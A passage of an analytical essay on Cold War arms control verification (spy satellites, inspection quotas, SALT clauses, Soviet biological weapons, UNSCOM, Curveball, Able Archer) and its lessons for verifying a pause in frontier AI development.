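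### How the Soviet objections faded

Soviet diplomats at first tried to have spy satellites banned, but their country's own achievements in space had weakened their legal case. When American balloons drifted over the Soviet Union in 1956, Soviet lawyers claimed sovereignty over the air to an unlimited height. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which passed over other countries without their permission. A study released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American satellites, notes that Soviet writers then needed a theory under which Sputnik was legal and "space espionage" was not.

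*Surveillance from Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over spy satellites. Soviet lawyers objected to the satellites' purpose, holding that espionage was an international wrong wherever it took place, even though every country practised it. The Americans compared a satellite to a ship watching a coast from the high seas, and a senior defence official, Donald Quarles, had said that the United States would not object to Soviet satellites doing the same. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on reconnaissance satellites in a draft declaration at the United Nations. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* reports that a Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Blagonravov, also suggested that year that cooperation in space would go more smoothly if both countries gave up military reconnaissance from orbit.

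By July 1962, the United States had decided how to resist this pressure. According to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), it would defend the principle of observing from space while saying as little as possible about the satellites themselves. Officials would avoid the word "reconnaissance" where they could and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. They would draw no attention to American work on anti-satellite weapons, and would spread the idea that attacking or interfering with another country's spacecraft in peacetime was illegal. Ten years later, two treaties included a version of that idea.

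The Soviet Union now had spy satellites too, which probably mattered more. In July 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Soviet satellites were definitely taking photographs. That summer Khrushchev told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that the satellites were photographing the United States and offered to show him some of the pictures.

CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a memorandum to senior officials, tried to explain why Soviet complaints about American reconnaissance satellites had declined over the previous eighteen months. It concluded that the Soviet Union knew about the satellites and was prepared "for the moment" to live with them, partly because it had no feasible way to stop them. The memorandum called its evidence inconclusive, and its explanation was a guess about Soviet motives, but the timing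 is consistent with it. An attached study observed that the satellites now gave the United States the Open Skies coverage that Eisenhower had requested in 1955 and Khrushchev had refused.

Silence about the satellites probably helped both sides, because Soviet leaders could ignore them more easily if American presidents did not discuss them in public. An American intelligence estimate in 1960 warned that admitting to the satellites would force the Soviet Union to react, and the US government did not declassify even the fact of satellite reconnaissance until 1978.

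### Three inspections or seven

As the two governments came to accept satellites, they failed to agree on inspectors for nuclear tests. The dispute began with a pause in testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three rushed through many tests before the moratorium took hold seven months later. It lasted nearly three years without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and the wish to win over world opinion among the problems in the talks on a permanent ban.

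The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, so better detection of secret tests would not have prevented the moratorium's collapse. The Soviet Union must have prepared its large test series while the moratorium was still in force. An AI developer could similarly keep every promise during a pause while assembling the chips, data and plans for a large training run to start on the day the pause ended.

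The treaty talks begun during the moratorium continued after it collapsed. Instruments outside a country could detect most tests in the air, in space or under water, but seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection and offered two or three visits a year. He believed an American negotiator had hinted at two to four, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. By April 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), the West had reduced its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven, and the Soviet Union was still offering three.

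The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. If seismographs left 40 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a 7.5% chance of a visit under the Soviet offer and 17.5% under the Western one. For six tests, the chance of at least one visit would be 39% and 71%. Both assumptions are simplifications, and real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors. But governments could not calculate how much risk to accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both quotas political judgements. Opponents of a ban could also point to real methods of muffling an explosion and assume the conditions that most favoured a cheat.

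The Soviet Union feared that inspectors checking for nuclear tests would see other things it wanted to keep secret. John F. Kennedy addressed this fear in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963). He would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. He also admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military installation, and he had no specific solution for that case.

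Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, thought in July 1962 that no such precaution would be enough. In a message quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the West wanted to locate his missiles, but that it was probably more important to him to "conceal his relative weakness". Khrushchev therefore had reason to keep inspectors out even if he intended to obey the ban, which complicates the usual reading of secrecy as a sign of cheating.

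In a last attempt at compromise, the West proposed a fixed total of inspections, reportedly 30, spread over seven years. The proposal failed. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned the tests they could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. This avoided the inspection problem but allowed underground tests to continue for decades.

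### What the 1972 clauses protect

By the time the two governments negotiated limits on missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they had a way to avoid most of the argument over access. On 26 May 1972 they signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement restricted the missiles themselves for five years.

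The Interim Agreement was in effect a pause. Each side promised not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though it could finish those it had begun. According to the official commentary reproduced with the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States then had 1,054 ICBMs in service and estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618 in service or under construction. The agreement gave no total for either country's ICBMs, but it could work without one because satellites could detect the digging of a new silo.

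Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three promises about monitoring. Each side will use its national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither side will interfere with the other's national technical means when they are used this way (the non-interference clause). Neither will deliberately conceal anything in a way that impedes this checking. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent that such monitoring is acceptable.

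Neither agreement says what national technical means are. Everyone understood the phrase to include satellites, but the United States did not yet admit to having spy satellites, so the vagueness was convenient. It also had limits that matter for any attempt to copy it:

| Activity | Position under the 1972 clauses |
|---|---|
| Photographing silos from orbit to count them | Protected |
| Blinding or destroying a satellite that is checking the treaty | Forbidden |
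| Putting a new cover over a launcher to prevent counting | Forbidden if deliberate and if it impedes verification |
| Keeping a long-standing roof over a shipyard | Allowed, because current construction practices need not change |
| Hiding work that the agreements do not limit | Allowed |
| Flying a spy plane through the other side's airspace | Unprotected, because it violates sovereignty |
| Recruiting an agent in a missile factory | Unprotected, even if the agent reports only on compliance |

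The allowance for existing practices worried the United States enough that its delegation made a formal statement about submarines at their berths and in fitting-out yards. The clauses also did not stop either country from developing anti-satellite weapons, as long as it did not use them against satellites verifying the treaties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that both sides used spies as well as satellites to check these agreements, but neither protected the other's spies, and the Soviet Union could still imprison or execute them.

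Negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. They counted launchers, which are large and stay in one place, but not missiles in storage. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be difficult to verify. When the Soviet Union refused, the Americans withdrew the proposal and declared that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The agreement still allowed most modernisation. A country could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15%, but it could put a better missile inside. An equivalent AI agreement would freeze the building of new data centres but let developers keep improving their models in the old ones.

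The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Either side could raise ambiguous activities or accidental interference with its satellites there before publicly accusing the other of cheating.

### Krasnoyarsk: a violation seen from space

The most important test of the ABM Treaty came in 1983, when American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Radars that give early warning of missile attack can also help direct a defence against it, so Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood roughly 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

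The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The defence was clever because an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose or for use as national technical means. The photographs could show where the radar was and which way it faced, but its purpose had to be inferred. The United States called the radar a violation, which the Soviet Union denied for years. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group from the US Congress visit the unfinished site. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that building it had openly violated the treaty.

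Satellites had therefore caught a real violation, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit it, and did so under a reforming government that wanted better relations with the West. The delay did little harm, because the radar was still unfinished and one radar could not have defended the country. A developer that broke an AI pause might finish training in months, so a six-year argument over whether a busy data centre was serving customers would be settled too late to matter.

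Baker's review of nuclear verification found that the strongest systems had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, but those systems used inspections or a worldwide network of sensors as well as national technical means, and the 1972 agreements relied on a weaker arrangement. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered. The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones, is a reason not to assume that there was little to find.

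### Telemetry: where toleration ended

When a country tests a missile, the missile's instruments radio back measurements such as acceleration and fuel use. Engineers need these measurements, called telemetry, to improve the missile. Foreign listeners can use them to work out how large a load the missile carries and whether it is a new type. By the late 1970s the United States depended on intercepted Soviet telemetry to check the limits on new missiles that the two countries were negotiating in a second agreement, SALT II.

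Some Americans already doubted Soviet good faith. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, before the negotiations ended, contrasted "growing skepticism" with the euphoria of 1972 and pointed to signs that the Soviet Union was finding ways to hamper American monitoring. In 1978 Soviet engineers encrypted much of the telemetry from several missile tests, and the issue delayed the final stage of the talks.

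As a compromise, the SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, let each side transmit its telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form, except where this deliberately withheld information and impeded verification. The United States would not list the measurements it needed for verification, because the list would have revealed what it could intercept. The Soviet Union could therefore encrypt a great deal and maintain that it was within the rules. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused it of breaking them. The treaty had never entered into force, and by then the two governments were observing its limits only as a political commitment.

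Satellite photographs and telemetry intercepts were both products of national technical means, but the Soviet Union treated them differently for two reasons. Hiding hundreds of silos from satellites would have been extremely difficult, while encrypting a radio signal was easy. Telemetry was also more sensitive, because it revealed how well a missile worked and not just that it existed. For the same reasons, telemetry is a closer parallel than silo photographs to an AI developer's internal records.

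The START treaty of 1991 eventually solved the problem by generally requiring each side to broadcast its telemetry without encryption and to give the other side recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. Because the two sides had agreed to share the data, collecting it was no longer spying. The arrangement required a much better political relationship than the one in 1979, and it came with regular inspections.

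### Did satellites keep the peace?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the best-known case for satellites in *The Long Peace* (1987), his study of why the United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war. One reason, he argued, was that satellites made it much harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen, so each government had less reason to fear one or to strike first. They also let the two countries limit weapons without trusting each other. He thought this revolution in reconnaissance might be as important as the invention of nuclear weapons. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* similarly credits the non-interference clauses with calming nerves and slowing arms races for decades.

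The missile gap supports the first part of this, since a government that knows it is ahead has less reason to panic. But knowing the truth did not stop the arms race. While satellites photographed both arsenals, the United States went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 in 1972, and the Soviet Union went from 4 to more than 1,600. The build-up might have been larger without the photographs, but there is no way to test that.

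Exposing weakness can also be dangerous. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead in nuclear strength, and Khrushchev knew his bluff had failed. A year later he was secretly putting shorter-range missiles into Cuba. Historians disagree about his reasons, but one was probably to close a gap that was now public. Similarly, in the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues, better information about who is ahead can make competitors take more risks.

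There is also evidence that the United States wanted satellites for more than reassurance. *Hunting the Red Bear* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2024) summarises work by the historian Aaron Bateman, who used newly declassified documents to show that satellites were part of a Pentagon effort to gain a military edge through advanced technology. That effort encouraged the development of anti-satellite weapons and so contributed to an arms race in space. Photographs used to count missile silos could also be used to target them. On balance, the record supports a narrower claim than Gaddis's. Satellites made particular limits on missiles possible and corrected some dangerous errors, but it is much less certain that they prevented a war.

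### What made toleration possible

The weapons covered by the 1972 agreements were large, fixed in place and countable. Frontier AI training partly shares these traits. Daley places a big cluster of chips somewhere between a missile silo and a biological laboratory, because it is a conspicuous industrial site but may do permitted and forbidden work on the same machines. Research and the internal use of a withheld model have almost none of these traits.

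Both countries also gained from being able to watch each other. Soviet objections declined as the Soviet Union acquired its own satellites, and by 1972 neither side expected an overwhelming advantage from a few more launchers. The same balance may not exist in AI. As Daley argues, a country that expects a lead to give it a lasting monopoly has little reason to let its rivals know what it is doing. In a unilateral pause, the country that has stopped benefits from being believed, but a rival that is still racing may gain nothing from being watched. A joint pause would be more like the Cold War arrangement.

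The third condition was that neither side could easily stop the other's satellites. The Soviet Union shot down the U-2 when it could, and it tolerated CORONA partly because it had no good alternative. Toleration became a legal commitment only later. Satellites that photograph data centres would have much the same advantage today, since attacking one would be conspicuous and dangerous. By contrast, a developer that discovers a foreign agent on its staff, or an intruder in its network, can remove either at once and has every reason to do so. Attitudes can change, and War on the Rocks recalls that overhead photography once caused as much outrage as cyber intrusions do now. But the acceptance of satellites did not make it acceptable to fly spy planes over another country's territory.

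Satellite photographs did not give a rival the weapons they showed. A Soviet analyst could not learn how to build an American missile from a picture of its silo. A satellite picture of a data centre likewise contains no model weights. But a spy with access to the computers that hold a developer's training records may also be able to reach the weights, and a copied model works as well as the original.

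Baker is optimistic that engineers could solve much of this problem by designing ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to disclose even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Daley doubts that even narrow reports would stay harmless, because a series of them might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its next model is due. Revealing those details would still give away far less than revealing the model itself, and a government that wanted the pause to last might accept that.

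## Agents, defectors and inspectors: what human sources added and where they misled

Cold War satellites worked best against things with one obvious use, such as missile silos. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and an army that goes on alert may be planning an attack or expecting one. To find out which, governments had to rely on defectors, agents or inspectors. These sources exposed one of the largest known breaches of an arms control treaty. They also helped persuade the United States that Iraq still had weapons it had destroyed years before.

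### Weapons work in Soviet laboratories

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It forbids members to develop or produce biological weapons but allows work on disease agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, and it set up no inspections. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided to do the opposite at about the same time. From about 1972 they built a new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable for war.

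Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which had a civilian cover. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, described it after his defection as a state pharmaceutical agency whose main job was to develop and produce weapons. His book *Biohazard* describes a wider network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Vaccine makers also need fermenters, test animals and staff who can handle dangerous microbes, so a photograph of such a site proved very little.

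The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. American satellites and listening posts collected relevant evidence that spring, but analysts recognised its importance only after Russian émigrés began to spread rumours of a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the rumours to a small Russian-language newspaper in West Germany, which printed a brief report in October. The rumours led American analysts to re-examine the spring's images and intercepts, and they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

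That month the CIA thought the evidence too weak to blame a weapons site. By 1980 it considered the case circumstantial but "compelling". The Soviet government said people had eaten contaminated meat, a good cover story because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical, partly because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April also said he had noticed nothing extraordinary. In 1988, after Soviet scientists had presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

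Even proof of a leak would not have settled the question, because the convention allowed defensive research and a defensive laboratory can also have an accident. Settling it required someone to explain what the anthrax was for.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described a huge programme that was developing genetically engineered pathogens. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that President George Bush did not raise the matter when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks later, at a time when Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position were more pressing. The American and British ambassadors did not deliver a formal protest until May 1990.

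Internal Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained show how officials prepared for such questions. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Gorbachev a letter on the programme so selective that Hoffman concludes Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. An agent in Gorbachev's office might therefore have stolen a genuine document and passed on a falsehood. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

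Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth to Bush in February 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in public that May. Alibek defected later that year and gave a fuller account of the programme. Meselson was now able to take a team to Sverdlovsk. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and a map showed that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. In 1994 he published his conclusion that the anthrax had come from the military site. He and American weapons experts still disagreed about whether less than a gram or several pounds had escaped, which mattered because the smaller amount was compatible with defensive research.

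The official admission came 13 years after the outbreak, and the first senior defector came about 17 years after the new programme began. This is a discouraging precedent for the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies heavily on whistleblowers, though Soviet scientists had far less freedom to travel or talk than most AI researchers do. Defectors could also describe the laboratories much better than the leaders' intentions. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know why the Politburo had ordered the programme, and that the documents that might explain it remain secret.

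### An American halt that Moscow doubted

The United States stopped making biological weapons in 1969, but its intelligence services may have persuaded the Soviet Union that it had not. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) summarises a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who argue that American operatives spread false stories about a continuing secret programme. They contend that, at the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing the same.

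One channel was apparently Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported that Polyakov gave his Soviet superiors false information about an American programme. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time the information arrived. The false information can't be the whole explanation, since Zilinskas dates their decision to build a new programme to 1969–1971. He also thinks Soviet biologists used the military argument to get support for genetic engineering, in which their country was behind. But the episode shows that deception for one purpose can discredit a true promise made for another. A counterintelligence service that fed a rival's agent false stories about secret research would discredit an AI pause in the same way.

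### UNSCOM and the cost of borrowed access

Iraq also destroyed weapons and was not believed, partly through its own fault. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and destroy them under supervision. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would carry out inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle the nuclear programme. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present and without records that could later satisfy them.

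Iraq continued to deny that it had ever made biological weapons until July 1995. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. His defection also led Iraq to hand over a large number of documents, which showed that its earlier programmes had been larger than it had admitted. Western governments emphasised the documents and said little about the destruction. The documents were real evidence that Iraq had lied, and they made it harder to believe Kamel's true claim that the weapons were gone.

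UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own. Governments lent it experts and intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 for it, this time with UN authority. Iraqi security units were moving material and documents ahead of the inspectors, so UNSCOM began to intercept their communications to learn how the concealment worked. The same units protected Saddam, whom the American government wanted to remove, so information about their movements and communications was useful both for disarming Iraq and for overthrowing him.

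In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own intelligence purposes. The Post added in March that American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders. UNSCOM's chairman insisted that the commission had worked only for disarmament. But American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and their targets included some of the security organisations that UNSCOM had studied.

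Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back for almost four years. The spying was only one reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start and had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports. But the spying gave Iraq a grievance that other governments could recognise, and the commission never recovered. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from their governments. The new body's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

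The collapse of UNSCOM was also a loss for American intelligence. The inspectors had been able to go inside suspicious buildings in Iraq. After they left, analysts had to rely on satellite pictures, old suspicions and the stories of exiles.

### Curveball, and why Iraq was not believed

The most damaging of those stories came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on his claims but did not let American officers interrogate him. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had relied almost entirely on him for its claims that Iraq had such laboratories.

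The invented trucks explained why satellites could not find a factory. Seeing nothing can't count against a hypothesis that predicts there will be nothing to see. In the earlier worked example, finding nothing made a genuine pause more likely only because the sensors would have caught some cheating, whereas the satellites might have caught none if Curveball had been right.

Other sources seemed to support Curveball. When Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003, he cited four sources, including Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of the four a fabricator the previous May, but the warning had not reached the people who prepared the speech. Powell also had not heard that some CIA officers doubted Curveball. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told The Guardian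 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry also judged that the reports Britain had received on Iraqi production of biological agents were seriously flawed.

Satellite images also led to false alarms. Analysts saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots and thought the trucks were there to support chemical weapons. They also saw more activity at suspect sites during 2002, but the Silberman-Robb commission found that part of the apparent increase came from the satellites taking more pictures.

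Some people did tell the CIA the truth. According to the journalist James Risen's book *State of War* (2006), the agency asked about thirty relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to question the scientists in 2002. All the relatives reported that the programmes were dead, and the agency did not pass this on to policymakers. One such report would be weak evidence, because a scientist might deny an active programme out of fear or loyalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the programmes have stopped, and expects 90% of scientists to say so if it is true and 80% to say so if it is false. One denial raises the analyst's estimate to only 11%, but thirty independent denials raise it to about 79%. The real denials would not have been independent if the scientists were all repeating an official line, but thirty weak reports in agreement deserved more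 attention than they apparently received.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stocks of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, while inspections were still under way. Charles Duelfer's 2004 report for the CIA established that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its plans for biological weapons by about 1996. This authoritative account came after the invasion and thirteen years after Iraq's main act of compliance.

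Duelfer also found that Saddam had hoped to restart weapons work after sanctions ended, so Western suspicion of his intentions had some basis. Saddam had to satisfy the inspectors to get sanctions lifted, but he also feared Iran, which he had fought for eight years, and wanted it to think he might still have chemical weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering his weakness than about how the United States would react. Some of his generals believed the weapons existed until he told them otherwise in December 2002. A spy who had recruited one of those generals before then would have got a sincere but wrong answer.

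Khrushchev had similarly tried to hide how few missiles he had. Both leaders treated admitting weakness as more dangerous than arousing suspicion. A government whose developers had paused might also hint to a third country that they had something powerful in reserve, and the rival trying to verify the pause would hear those hints too.

### How inspectors use intelligence tips

The IAEA learned from failure and has a better arrangement for using secret information than UNSCOM had. States tell the agency what nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and inspectors check these declarations. Before the 1990s the system focused on declared sites, and Baker notes that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The worst example was Iraq, whose secret nuclear work brought it close to a weapon despite inspections.

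After that failure, governments strengthened the system. States can now sign voluntary agreements called Additional Protocols, which allow wider inspections, and Baker says these make it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site. The agency still has no spies, so it looks for undeclared sites by combining its own limited information with tips from national intelligence services. It can then ask the state for an explanation or access. If the state refuses, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

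An intelligence service can point inspectors to a building without explaining how it knew, and other governments can then rely on what the inspectors find rather than on the accuser's word. In the early 1990s the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had not learned what was at the sites, but the refusal was public and hard to explain innocently.

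Inspectors can also expose a bad tip. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared names and details in them with public information and quickly found that the documents were forged. Its director general reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, but the finding did not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

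Governments decide which tips to pass on, and they may withhold information that is embarrassing or could expose a source. The agency can reduce this bias by hearing from several countries, but it can't remove it. When one side announces an AI pause on its own, there is no neutral body to receive tips. A rival whose spies found evidence of a violation would have to accuse the developer directly, and anyone who distrusted the rival could dismiss the accusation.

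### RYAN: looking for signs of attack

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union ran a very large human intelligence effort to find out what the United States intended. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, did not trust American leaders' statements that they had no plan to attack first. In May 1981 he told a closed meeting of KGB officers that Washington was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes the operation that followed, called RYAN after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to collect signs of a coming attack early enough for Moscow to respond.

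The fear had some basis. Early in the Reagan presidency, American ships and aircraft began probing Soviet borders to unsettle Soviet commanders. The United States was also about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet planners thought could reach targets in the Soviet Union within four to six minutes. Fischer thinks RYAN was meant partly to make up for gaps in Soviet radar and other technical warning systems.

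The KGB's methods were poor. In February 1983 it gave its stations seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including checking how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, judges many of these to be very poor indicators, though a few, such as activity at missile depots, might have meant something. The number of tasks was also a problem. If each of twenty independent indicators had a 10% chance of looking suspicious in peacetime, there would be an 88% chance of at least one suspicious sign at every check, and some reports were due every two weeks.

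The orders also warned that an attack would probably be disguised as an exercise. Preparations that looked like an exercise could then count as evidence of an attack, much as a satellite photograph that showed nothing was consistent with Curveball's story about the trucks.

Intelligence officers who doubted the operation still supplied reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming information they did not believe because Moscow had demanded it. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the operation a "burdensome waste of time", but he set up a round-the-clock centre for it. A government that asks its agents for signs of cheating may well receive them even if its rival is complying.

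Moscow also fed political, military and economic information into a computer model. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, report that the model weighed 40,000 factors and estimated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power. It is doubtful that this influenced anyone much. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, quotes a senior KGB official telling the East Germans, a month before the most dangerous moment, that RYAN was still with the service's research institute and that its "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. Collection continued anyway. A year after the scare, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed political, military and other signs to watch for. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, date the joint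 work with East Germany from 1981 to 1989.

### How near was war in November 1983?

From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year it used new procedures and message formats and simulated a gradual move from normal readiness to a general alert. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram on the night of 8 or 9 November, wrongly telling its stations that American forces in Europe had gone on alert. Headquarters suggested several explanations, including that the countdown to an attack had begun. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions to watch the exercise, and some aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

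Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert. In 1989, as he was retiring, he wrote a memorandum warning that raising it might have been disastrous. The memorandum prompted a review by a presidential advisory board, which had access to American intelligence files and drew on more than 75 interviews. In its 1990 report, which Jones and colleagues published, the board found that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the Soviet fear was genuine, and thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to strike first or hit back.

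Miles disagrees, citing sources from the Soviet side. The East German defence minister told his country's leader that the exercise would be much like those of earlier years. East German military intelligence knew the script in advance and wrote that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Several Soviet generals later said nobody had expected an attack. One said they monitored the communications NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles also argues, as CIA analysts had in 1984, that leaders who feared an imminent nuclear war would have put far more than a few air units on alert.

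The evidence on each side has weaknesses. Retired generals have reason to remember themselves as calm, and Gordievsky's telegram is missing from the KGB papers he later published. The National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, cites the Soviet defence minister's public warning, days after Able Archer, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. It also cites a Soviet missile forces commander who said his troops went on combat alert. Yet it accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles does not deny that 1983 was tense. The documents are much better evidence of real fear in parts of the Soviet leadership and armed forces than of the popular story that the world was minutes from war. Nobody knows what would have happened if Perroots had recommended an alert of his own.

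Gordievsky mainly helped explain what the sensors had picked up. Aircraft on alert could mean fear, intimidation or a routine response to an exercise. The advisory board later wondered what national technical means would show when a frightened military was only reacting defensively. Gordievsky reported that some people in Moscow thought the West might attack, and Britain passed this on to Washington.

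American officials were slow to accept Gordievsky's reports. Some suspected that the British were using them to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles, and the CIA's 1984 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending. The National Security Archive (2025) contrasts this with Reagan's diary entry for 18 November 1983, in which he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. Fischer thinks election-year politics probably did more than Gordievsky to soften Reagan's tone in 1984, although the reports seem to have affected him.

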